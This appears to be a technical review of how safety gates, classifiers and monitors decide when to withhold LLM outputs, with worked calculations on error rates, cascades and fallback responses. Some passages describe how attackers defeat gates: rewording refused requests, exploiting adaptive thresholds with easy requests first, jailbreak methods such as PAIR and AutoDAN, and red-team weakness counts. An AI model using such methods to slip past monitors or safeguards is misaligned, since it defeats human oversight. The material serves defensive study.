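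This requirement is hard to meet in practice. Chen and Li tried to certify 72 combinations of model, token limit and error target on Omni-MATH. They succeeded with three, all of which permitted 30% of the released answers to be wrong.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports similar difficulty on a wider range of tasks, including trivia questions and finding names in text. He tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with permitted error rates between 5% and 20%. The most successful method certified 80 of them, and none of those exceeded its target on the main test data. Part of the difficulty is that the observed error rate must be below the target by a margin that allows for sampling error. With the simplest method, 90% confidence and 200 released answers, this margin is 8.7 percentage points, so a developer with a 10% target would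 need an observed error rate of about 1.3% or less.

### How much a gate must withhold

To meet some error-rate targets, a gate must withhold a large share of answers, however good its score is. Kotte derives the minimum value of this share, w, from the model's overall error rate μ and the permitted error rate α among released answers.

- Released answers make up a share 1 − w of the total, so they can contribute at most α(1 − w) to the overall error rate.
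- Withheld answers can contribute at most w, which happens if all of them are wrong.

All the model's errors are in one group or the other, so

μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w

and therefore

w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target error rate among released answers is 5%, the gate must withhold at least 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%, of answers. Out of 1,000 answers with 300 errors, it could withhold 264 wrong ones and release the other 736, of which 36 (4.9%) would be wrong.

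Only a gate that never withholds a correct answer can reach this minimum. If a share q of the withheld answers are wrong, q replaces the 1 in the denominator. With q = 0.6, the gate in the example must withhold 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%, of all answers. A score that ranks answers better can reduce that figure, but more calibration data cannot.

A more accurate model lowers the minimum share of answers that a gate must withhold. At a 10% target, the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Kotte tested had an error rate of 55% on TriviaQA, so a gate would have to withhold at least half of the model's answers. The 72-billion-parameter version had an error rate of 27%, so the minimum falls to 19%. These models are from 2024, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for describing current systems.

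For rare harms, the formula gives a minimum near zero. If 1% of replies are harmful and the developer permits harm in 5% of released replies, a gate that releases everything meets the target. A limit on the share of *harmful* replies that the gate releases, calibrated only on harmful examples, is more useful here because it does not become easier to meet when harm is rare.

### When future cases differ from past ones

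**Changes in traffic.** The proof no longer holds if exchangeability fails, and the gate's decisions may not reveal the failure. Qwen3.5-4B made few errors on DAPO but more on Omni-MATH. When Chen and Li applied the DAPO threshold to Omni-MATH, the gate still released every finished answer, and wrong answers exceeded the 6.5% target, reaching 9.8% of problems at the shorter token limit and 12.8% at the longer one.

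The expected rate of released errors in the new traffic also has a proven upper limit. It equals the target α plus the largest increase, across all possible thresholds, in how often an answer is both wrong and below the threshold in the new traffic compared with the old. With a target of 5% and a largest increase of 4 percentage points, the limit is 9%. But measuring that increase requires labelled examples from the new traffic, which a developer could use to set a new threshold instead. Setting new thresholds with 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems lowered the smaller model's rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

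A gate can become more permissive as conditions get worse. Singh and colleagues generated candidate movements by adding random noise to the model's preferred movement. When they raised the maximum noise from 0.20, the top of the calibrated range, to 0.25, the median unsafe rate among executed movements rose to 8.7%, and the share of movements that the gate allowed rose from 78% to 84%. Someone who monitored only the flag rate could have mistaken this for an improvement. The median unsafe rate was lower under some other changes, including a switch to a different set of tasks, where it was 4.4%.

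Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from news articles to social media posts. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and in the other two the gate released almost nothing. In every transfer, the model was wrong at least 40% of the time on the new dataset, so any threshold that met the target would have had to withhold at least a third of answers.

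**Users who adapt.** An attacker who rewrites a refused request until it passes produces cases that depend on the threshold, which breaks exchangeability. Even a correct 5% limit on misses gives weak protection against repeated attempts. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Attackers who learn from each refusal should do better. Honest users also adapt, by rephrasing harmless requests or taking them elsewhere, so introducing a gate can make the calibration set out of date.

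A conformal guarantee covers only the errors that the labels mark as errors. If reviewers mark wrong answers to 3% of requests as correct, the true rate of released errors could be as high as 9.5%, even with a 6.5% limit. Labels are easy to check for maths problems with known answers, but Chen and Li caution that trustworthy labels may be harder to get for open-ended questions.

Mislabelled examples do the most damage when their scores are extreme. Suppose that 10 of the 999 "harmless" replies in the earlier example are really harmful and have the ten highest harm scores. The threshold, which is the 990th smallest score, is then the lowest of those ten. The gate would refuse hardly any harmless replies, as intended, but would release any harmful reply that scored at or below that threshold.

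The calibration cases must also be new to the scoring method. A classifier tends to give unusually good scores to its own training examples, so a threshold based on them would be wrong for new ones. A score can stop working when the model changes. When Singh and colleagues applied a harm predictor trained for one robot model to a different one, the 5% target held in only 42% of splits.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

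A gate can also change its threshold as it learns whether its recent decisions were right. The best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, comes from a 2021 paper by Gibbs and Candès. A simple version for answers works as follows. The gate releases answer t if its confidence, a number from 0 to 1, is at least λₜ. Let eₜ be 1 if the gate releases the answer and it turns out to be wrong, and 0 otherwise. Then

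λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(eₜ − α)

where γ controls the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each released error raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.0005.

Adding up these changes over T requests gives

average of eₜ = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁) / (γT)

The threshold can never rise far above 1, because above 1 the gate releases nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold falls again. If λ starts at 0.5, the average error rate over 10,000 requests can exceed α by at most about half a percentage point. This bound holds for any sequence of requests, including one designed by an attacker, because the calculation does not assume exchangeability.

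However, the guarantee limits only a long-run average. After 1,000 requests without a released error, the threshold in the example has fallen by 0.5, so an attacker could send many easy requests first and then exploit the more permissive gate. Withheld answers also count as correct in the average, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among released answers. The gate must also receive feedback soon after each release on whether the answer was wrong, which is realistic for code that a program can test but much less so for medical advice.

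Kotte tested an adaptive method of this kind, but the update rule in the paper has its sign reversed, so it lowers the confidence threshold after an error instead of raising it. The results are therefore poor evidence for or against adaptive methods.

His paper also states an impossibility result for gates that get feedback only on the answers they release. If traffic can change arbitrarily, no such gate can guarantee the error rate among released answers at every moment unless it releases nothing. The gate gets no feedback on new traffic until it releases an answer, and that answer may already be wrong.

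Feedback on withheld answers avoids this problem because it lets a gate gather evidence before releasing anything. A monitor that used this feedback had no violations on the same 16 transfers between datasets, but it certified none of them, so it probably released few or no answers. On easier tasks, it released between 65% and 97% of answers and stayed within its error limit. This feedback required a person or a reliable program to check the withheld answers as well as the released ones.

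## How are several scores combined into one decision?

Large providers rarely rely on one score. A system may check the prompt, check the reply while the model writes it, and send doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. The system's overall error rate depends on the rule that combines these results into one decision and on whether the checks tend to fail on the same requests.

### Before, during or after the reply

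A check on the prompt can stop a request before the user sees any output, but its result doesn't depend on whether the model would answer harmfully. It delays the first word by the time it takes to run, unless it runs while the model starts writing.

A check on the finished reply can use the whole text, but it can't start until the model stops writing. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token reply takes 12 seconds to write, so if the program holds the reply back until the check is done, the user waits at least that long for the first word. If the program streams the reply instead, the user has received all 600 tokens before the check can flag it. Deleting them from the screen then achieves little if the user has already read or copied them.

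Checking the reply as it streams is a compromise. In the same example, a program could check batches of 25 tokens and show each batch only after it passes, which adds about half a second plus the time for the check. If a harmful passage starts at token 401 and the classifier flags it one batch late, the user has read 25 harmful tokens. The *exchange classifier* in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also works in batches, first checking the prompt alone and then checking each new part of the reply together with the prompt.

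Checking a reply as it streams can cause false refusals. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guard may block a partial reply when the model was about to give a safe and helpful answer. Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to be wrong. The 600-token reply in the example goes through 24 checks, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the gate would wrongly stop about 2.4% of harmless replies. The real figure would be lower because consecutive checks read much of the same text, but a developer should still measure false refusals per reply rather than per check.

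OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses the output stream when classifiers that read the model's activations indicate that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful. If it is harmless, the stream resumes, so a false alarm from the classifiers causes a short delay for the user.

OpenAI uses a slower monitor to watch for misalignment, meaning that the model acts outside the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files without being asked. The monitor runs alongside the model without delaying its work. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. A late flag matters more here than in a chat because the model may already have deleted the files.

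### Judging the reply, not the request

Many guards for models that accept images check only the request. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this causes most of these guards' false refusals, because a model often answers a harmful request with a refusal or a warning. Their guard, OutGuard, reads the model's internal activations and learns from labels that describe the reply, so a harmful request counts as a positive case only if the model gave harmful help.

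On Li and Zhan's main test, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of harmless replies from the model LLaVA 1.6 and 6.3% of those from Qwen 3.5, while the other guards blocked between 11% and 100%. Li and Zhan also tested an older detector, LoD, in its original form and after retraining it on the same reply labels as OutGuard. On LLaVA, retraining cut LoD's false refusals from 63% to 11% but raised its misses from 0.3% to 9.5%. On Qwen, retraining cut false refusals from 64% to 13% and raised misses only from zero to 0.3%. Most of the improvement in false refusals therefore seems to come from the labels rather than OutGuard's design.

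The test counts a block as a false refusal even when the model would have refused anyway. The user then gets a refusal either way, although the model's own refusal may contain useful advice. Users would notice the guard's effect most on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and OutGuard did poorly on these. XSTest is a collection of such requests, to which the researchers added generated images. OutGuard blocked 58% of them with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen, while the other guards blocked between 71% and 100%.

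Seeing the finished reply isn't enough to judge it accurately, either: ProGuard does so, yet it blocked 65% and 69% of harmless replies on the main test. Li and Zhan did not train ProGuard on their data, so it may have been applying a different standard of harm.

It is also unclear how early OutGuard can act. Li and Zhan describe it as deciding before the reply is complete, but they define its input as the activations for every token of the reply. A system that waits for all those activations has the same delay as any other check on a finished reply, plus about 0.2 seconds for OutGuard's calculation.

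### Any, most or all

Suppose five detectors each flag 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The share of each kind that the gate refuses depends heavily on how many detectors must flag a request.

| Gate refuses when | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen detector fires | 80% | 1% |
| Any of the five fires | 99.97% | 4.9% |
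| At least three fire | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| All five fire | 32.8% | almost none |

Under the "any" rule, a harmless request gets through only if all five detectors pass it, which has a probability of 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The gate refuses the other 4.9%. To bring that back to 1%, a developer would need thresholds strict enough that each detector flags only 0.2% of harmless requests, and each detector would then miss more harmful ones.

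Refusing a request only when every stage flags it reduces false refusals but lets more harmful requests through. If two stages flag requests independently and catch 98% and 97% of harmful ones, together they catch 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. If they wrongly flag 10% and 1% of harmless requests, only 0.1% of harmless requests are refused.

All these rules throw away information, because a score just below its threshold counts the same as a very low one. A developer can instead average the scores and apply one threshold to the result, so that two moderately high scores can together cause a refusal. The scores need comparable scales for this to work. If one detector's scores range from −20 to 20 and another's from −2 to 2, a plain average mostly reflects the first.

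### Errors that coincide

The majority rule would perform worse on real traffic than in the table, which assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Independence means that, among harmless requests, a false alarm from one detector makes a false alarm from another no more likely, and that the same is true of misses among harmful requests. This rarely holds, because detectors often learn from the same examples and all read the same text. A toxicologist's question may contain words that set off all five detectors, and a harmful request in a language with little training data may get past them all.

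Under the "any" rule, which refuses a request if any detector flags it, overlap between the detectors' false alarms does not raise the false refusal rate. If five detectors each have a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate is 5% when their false alarms never overlap and 1% when they always do, so the figure of 4.9% for independent detectors is close to the worst case. Overlap does raise the share of harmful requests that all the detectors miss. Five detectors that each miss 20% of harmful requests would jointly miss 0.03% if they were independent, but 20%, the same as a single detector, if they always missed the same ones.

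The two stages that must both fire stop between 95% and 97% of harmful requests, however much they overlap. False refusals can vary much more proportionally, from zero to 1% of harmless requests. The upper limit is ten times the 0.1% expected if the stages were independent.

The OutGuard system decides by majority vote among classifiers attached to different layers of one model, 18 of them for LLaVA. The layers are successive steps of the same computation, so these votes are probably far from independent.

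### Cascades

A *cascade* runs a detector that needs little compute on every case, and one that needs more compute only on the cases that the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on finding objects in images, where a fast first step discarded most of the regions that contained nothing of interest.

If the two stages use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per request, and the first sends a share e of requests to the second, the average compute per request is c₁ + e·c₂. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of requests, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what it would take to run the second stage on every request. The developer can set the first stage's threshold low because a flag there leads to another check, not a refusal. But a harmful request that the first stage doesn't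 flag never reaches the second.

**A system with five detectors.** Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, combine a cascade with scores for both harm and correctness. Their five detectors cover safety, the model's confidence, questions beyond its knowledge, whether the tone suits the setting, and repetition. Each threshold depends on the subject and on how far the system trusts the user:

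threshold = base + α · sensitivity of the subject − β · trust in the user

The safety detector has a base threshold of 0.8. Medical questions raise it to 0.95, and creative writing lowers it to 0.70. Sharma and colleagues call the medical setting stricter, which is true if a high score means that the text is safe. However, they compute the score by averaging keyword, sentiment and pattern scores, which are meant to detect toxicity and other dangers. If a high score means danger, a text that scores 0.8 would be blocked in a short story and released in a medical answer, the opposite of what they intend.

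On that second reading, averaging also lets low scores offset a high one. A prompt that fully matches a known dangerous pattern but has no suspicious keywords or sentiment would score (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, far below either threshold.

The cascade has four levels, from keyword checks that take under 1 millisecond to optional validators for difficult cases. Sharma and colleagues estimate the average delay as

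0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 50 = 4.3 milliseconds

The sum includes only the time spent at the level where each query stops. A query that reaches the third level has normally gone through the first two as well, and adding those times gives about 5.5 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time the model takes to write a candidate reply, which the confidence and repetition detectors need.

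The 0.7 is also doubtful because Sharma and colleagues describe the first level as catching about 70% of *obvious violations*, but the sum uses the figure as a share of all queries. Most real queries are harmless, so the estimate would hold only if the keyword check could safely clear most of them, and the check would also clear harmful requests that don't contain the listed words. Sharma and colleagues report fewer false refusals in medicine and creative writing, but they simulated the users' trust levels, so the experiment is not evidence that real account histories would make good thresholds.

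### Anthropic's two-stage system

The system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends for production watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is the linear probe on Claude's activations, which runs throughout the reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and computes

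z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's raw score is +2 and the classifier's is −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, equivalent to a harm score of 0.66. If the classifier's score is −4 instead, the result is −0.70 and the harm score falls to 0.33. The probe's score therefore still affects the result after escalation, and it takes a strong classifier score in the opposite direction to outweigh a strong probe score.

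Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score requests but do not act on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final score flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would be escalated and 500 refused, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

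Combining the two scores both improved detection and reduced compute. On a fixed set of attempts to extract weapons information, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer successful attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the Haiku classifier paired with a smaller external classifier, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers attribute this to the probe and the Haiku classifier sharing fewer errors, since their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. They chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure success, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they would on new attacks, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

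This table compares the final system with three earlier designs. A method counts as a serious weakness if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
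| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Part of the large drop in compute came from newer models and more efficient code, since the updated second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as the original exchange classifier. The rest came from sending less traffic to compute-intensive classifiers and replacing the first of them with a probe that needs almost no compute.

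The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are small. If the last two systems were equally strong, testers would find at most one weakness in the smaller campaign about half the time. Even compared with the 13 weaknesses found in the oldest design, a result this good would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The tests also differed, since the four systems protected three different Claude models, and for the last two systems the company changed the rewards and replaced half of the test questions.

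The final system refused about 140 more requests per million than the cascade of two classifiers. Its refusal rate of 0.05% was about a third lower than the 0.073% for Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* emphasises an 87% reduction from 0.38%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier paper on the original system.

These flag rates at least give an upper limit on false refusals, since a system that refuses 500 requests in a million can't wrongly refuse more than 500.

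The refusal rates are another case of thresholds that carry over poorly to new traffic. The researchers set the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, almost a twofold difference. In the cascade, the second classifier would have refused 0.1% of WildChat if used alone, and the whole system refused 0.036% of production traffic. Each production rate comes from a different period, so changes in traffic may explain some of the differences.

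More stages also mean more software that can fail. During development and testing, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could defeat the safeguards even when the classifiers worked, and it recommends end-to-end testing.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that determine whether a message is about one of these subjects. If any classifier flags the message, it goes to the second tier, a model trained to reason about safety, which assigns the reply to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. This design combines two of the rules above, because any first-tier classifier can escalate a message, but blocking a reply requires a positive result from both tiers. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

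Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, while OpenAI's checks for a topic. A harmless question about how viruses enter cells should therefore pass Anthropic's probe but reach OpenAI's second tier. OpenAI's approach sends more questions to the model that uses more compute when many users ask about biology, but its first tier has an easier task because it doesn't have to distinguish a student's question from an attacker's. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, OpenAI's second tier, a safety reasoner, makes the decision without a weighted contribution from the first tier.

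OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples and reported the share of high-risk cases that it caught.

| Subject | Checking the prompt | Checking the reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". If it means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, and all three figures refer to the same cases, then the checks miss many of the same cases. Independent checks would both miss 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%), but the monitor missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent checks would both miss 5.1%, but the monitor missed 19.4%. On this reading, checking both the prompt and the reply caught less than one percentage point more of the cybersecurity cases than checking the reply alone.

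OpenAI tries to limit such overlap between the monitor and the model. For biology, it trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". It also uses information about the account, somewhat as Sharma and colleagues propose. Astra refuses a wider range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and vetted researchers can get some help that the monitor would otherwise block.

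An outside test of Astra's full set of safeguards found that the stricter approach also refused more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The results include the model's own refusals as well as blocks, so they don't show how much of either increase came from the monitor.

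These results don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's system is better, because Anthropic mainly reports refusals on ordinary traffic and weaknesses found per query, while OpenAI reports the share of difficult cases caught.

### Estimating when a guard is wrong

A further score can estimate whether the guard's own verdict is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, developed one at Microsoft for services where privacy rules stop staff from reading users' messages, so nobody can label the guard's mistakes. Given a text x and the guard's verdict ŷ, a second model estimates

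c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

where y is the correct label. The second model learns from public labelled data and needs no access to the guard's internals.

The researchers tested three guards on 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text. In each test, they left one dataset out of training and used it as the unfamiliar traffic. The table shows how often each guard was right, and how often the best version of the second model was right about the guard. The best version was always GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples.

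| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

The guard has only two possible verdicts, so if one is wrong, the other is right. A program that reversed the guard's verdict whenever the second model classified it as wrong would be right exactly as often as the second model. The 84% is therefore also the accuracy of a combined guard. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being far more capable than the small guards it was checking, and the gain was largest for the weakest guard.

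Results also varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the highest average did better than trusting the guard on only 6 of the 13 datasets. It found 61% of the guard's errors, and 43% of its warnings were false. Faulkner and colleagues found that different second models sometimes failed on the same cases, so adding another model might not help.

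A developer could use the estimate to accept the guard's verdicts that are likely to be right and send the rest to a stronger model or, where privacy rules allow, to a person. At the best settings, the system could accept between 37.5% and 52% of verdicts, with 15% of those accepted being wrong. At least 48% of the traffic would need another check, compared with the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, although these datasets contain many more attacks than ordinary traffic does.

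Some privacy rules forbid even a program from reading the text. For that case, the researchers removed personal details, converted each text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, and added random noise. Given only this string and the guard's verdict, the second model was between 0.5 percentage points less accurate and 3.1 points more accurate than the guard.

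## What should the system do after a low score?

After choosing the scores and thresholds, a developer must still decide what the user gets in place of a withheld reply. Refusing is the simplest choice, but it leaves the user without an answer. The system can also repair the answer, ask for more information, or pass the request to another model or a person. Each option suits a different cause of failure, but a score often doesn't show the cause.

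### Matching the response to the failure

Dobriban groups the alternatives by whether they change the model's output, input or settings. The table lists the main responses and the problem each can solve.

| Likely problem | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful answer would be harmful | Refuse | A recipe for nerve gas |
| The question has several readings | Ask the user which one they mean | "When did they last win?" |
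| The model lacks a fact that a source contains | Retrieve the source and answer again | A law passed last week |
| The model usually gets this right but slipped | Generate a new answer | An error in long division |
| A long answer mixes true and false claims | Delete the doubtful claims | A biography |
| The question has no answer | Stop the reasoning early | A maths problem with a number missing |
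| Another model is more accurate or less dangerous | Switch models | A hard proof, or a request for attack code |
| A mistake would be serious and the user can wait | Send it to a person | A letter about a diagnosis |

Responding to a low score in the wrong way can waste effort or make things worse. Generating a new answer does little to correct a misconception the model learned in training, because the next answer will probably repeat it. Retrieving evidence for a harmful request may only make the harmful answer more accurate.

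If a model's answers disagree, it may lack knowledge or the question may be ambiguous. Retrieving a good source and sampling again can sometimes reveal which. If the answers now agree, the model probably lacked the fact. If they still differ, as they might for the question about the Eagles' Super Bowl win, it makes more sense to ask the user to clarify.

Human review works only for small numbers of cases. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them. At three minutes each, the 5,000 flagged cases take 250 hours to review, which is a full day's work for about 31 people.

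### Deleting doubtful claims

Dobriban's examples of trimming an answer include a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto for deleting false claims. A program that does this can work in five steps:

1. The model writes a full answer.
2. A second prompt splits the answer into claims that someone could check separately.
3. The program gives each claim a confidence, such as the share of ten fresh answers that support it.
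4. It deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below a threshold.
5. The model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

The table shows an invented biography after the third step.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1931 | 0.9 | Yes |
| She trained as a chemist | 0.8 | Yes |
| She published a famous result in 1962 | 0.7 | Yes |
| She won a national prize in 1968 | 0.5 | No |
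| She later retracted the famous result | 0.4 | Yes |
| She wrote twelve books | 0.2 | No |

Conformal calibration can set the threshold. For each answer in a calibration set, reviewers label the claims and the program records the highest confidence among the false claims (0.5 here), or 0 if there are none. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these values. If a new answer comes from the same traffic, its value has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. When it doesn't, every false claim is at or below the threshold, so the program deletes them all.

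If the threshold is 0.6, deletion removes both false claims from the biography, but it also removes the mention of the retraction. Each remaining sentence is true, yet the reader is left believing that the famous result stands. Deletion can do similar damage to medical advice if it removes a warning and keeps the recommendation. In a proof, removing one step can leave the later steps without support.

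The guarantee covers none of these losses, because it applies only to false claims left in the answer. An empty answer has none, so a program could meet any target by deleting everything. The better the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones, the fewer true claims the program has to delete, but Kang and colleagues found that scores separate them poorly in long biographies. Suppose 45 of 150 claims are false, and a threshold removes 80% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. The program deletes 78 claims, 42 of them true, and 9 of the remaining 72 are still false.

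Some alternatives keep more of the text. Dobriban lists methods that highlight the doubtful claims in an answer so that readers can check them. Other methods reword an answer until it is correct at a suitable level of detail, for example by changing "in 1968" to "in the late 1960s".

### Trying again

A system can also discard a stopped draft and generate another. Suppose 20% of drafts are bad, and the gate misses 10% of bad drafts and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. A system that refuses after one stopped draft would answer 78% of requests, 76% with good drafts (0.80 × 0.95) and 2% with bad ones (0.20 × 0.10).

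If the system keeps trying until a draft passes, and each draft is independent of the others, it answers every request. The share with bad output is the share of passing drafts that are bad:

0.02 / (0.76 + 0.02) ≈ 2.6%

Most of the benefit comes from the second draft.

| Drafts allowed | Requests answered | Requests with bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 2.44% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 2.54% |
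| No limit | 100% | 2.56% |

In every row, 2.6% of the answers users receive are bad, so retrying does not make those answers less reliable. It also takes little computation here, since the system averages only 1.28 drafts per request.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that drafts are independent. Suppose instead that the model writes only good drafts for 80% of requests and only bad drafts for the other 20%. The overall share of bad drafts is the same, and refusing after one draft still releases bad output on 2% of requests. Allowing three drafts makes it more likely that a bad one will pass the gate, and bad output reaches 5.4% of requests. With no limit, a bad draft eventually passes for every request in the 20% group, so bad output reaches 20% of all requests.

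Real requests probably fall between these cases, so a developer should measure errors for the whole loop. If a threshold was calibrated on first drafts, its guarantee doesn't apply to the output of a loop that generates drafts until one passes.

Retries are more useful when the program changes something between drafts, such as by adding a retrieved document or telling the model what was wrong with the last attempt. Developers can also train the model with the filter in place, so that more first drafts pass.

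### Stopping a line of reasoning

When a question leaves out information needed to answer it, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before inventing an answer. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) detect such questions by counting phrases like "impossible to determine" in the model's reasoning. They found 102 of these phrases by comparing four models' reasoning on school maths problems with and without a necessary piece of information.

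Their program checks the model's working every 250 tokens. Under one of their two rules, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far and stops the model if this density is too high. To allow for the repeated checks, the program bases the threshold on the highest density that each calibration example reaches at any check. With 99 answerable questions and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maximums. The rule then stops the model on at most 5% of answerable questions that resemble the calibration set. Calibration needs no unanswerable questions, which helps because nobody can list every way users will leave something out.

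The other rule compares the count with the number expected by that point. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases in normal working, and N is the count after t tokens,

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 5 phrases. If the program finds 12, Z is 3.1. With a 5% target and 16 planned checks, the cut-off is about 2.7, so the model stops.

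Phrase density varies more in short stretches of text than in long ones, and only the second rule allows for this. With a density threshold of 0.01, the first rule stops the model after 3 phrases in 250 tokens or 41 in 4,000. The second rule stops it after 5 phrases in 250 tokens or 33 in 4,000. The second rule's error rate is approximate because it treats the gaps and the repeated checks as independent. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is inaccurate.

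Stopping saves computation but doesn't produce a reply. Xie and colleagues suggest that the system then summarise its reasoning to show where the uncertainty is, ask the user for the missing information, or decline to answer.

They also describe the method as compatible with closed models, but it needs the text of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, says a summary of Claude's reasoning is available and warns that a classifier may block requests for the full text. A customer would have to count phrases in the summary, where they may be much rarer.

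### A diagnosis before the correction

When a model wrongly complies with a harmful request, its activations may contain little sign that the request is harmful, or a clear sign that doesn't lead to a refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) built a system called Sentinel that measures the two separately.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP module, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Weng and colleagues studied 18 pairs of models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Even before that training, probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones more easily in the attention modules' results. The training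 mainly strengthened the MLP modules' push towards refusal, mostly in the last quarter of the layers.

Sentinel's perception score, P, measures whether the model's activations mark the prompt as harmful. It is the average of the outputs of probes on several attention modules, after those outputs are put on a common scale.

The decision score, D, measures the movement towards refusal. The program converts the residual stream h into logits z, as if the model were about to choose a token, and compares words that begin refusals with words that begin compliance:

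R(h) = log Σ exp(z_refuse) − log Σ exp(z_comply)

D is the average change in R that the selected MLP modules cause. If an MLP module changes the two sums from 5 and 20 to 20 and 5, R rises from −1.39 to 1.39, and that module contributes 2.77 to the average.

In the three models that Weng and colleagues plotted, ordinary requests scored low on both P and D, and harmful requests that the models refused scored high on both. ReNeLLM, an attack that wraps a harmful request in another task, produced the lowest P and a fairly low D. Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, produced a higher P than ReNeLLM but still a low D. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had a higher P, and usually a higher D, than those they answered.

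Sentinel calculates its measurements after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything. A classifier uses the values at each layer to estimate whether the request is harmful and whether the model will comply. Sentinel then adds a reminder about safety, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. The table shows average results for eight models that don't use long reasoning.

| Response | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
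|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Always a safety reminder | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Always a helpfulness reminder | 68.2% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Always both reminders | 45.7% | 0.1% | 76.7% |
| Sentinel, P only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, D only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% |
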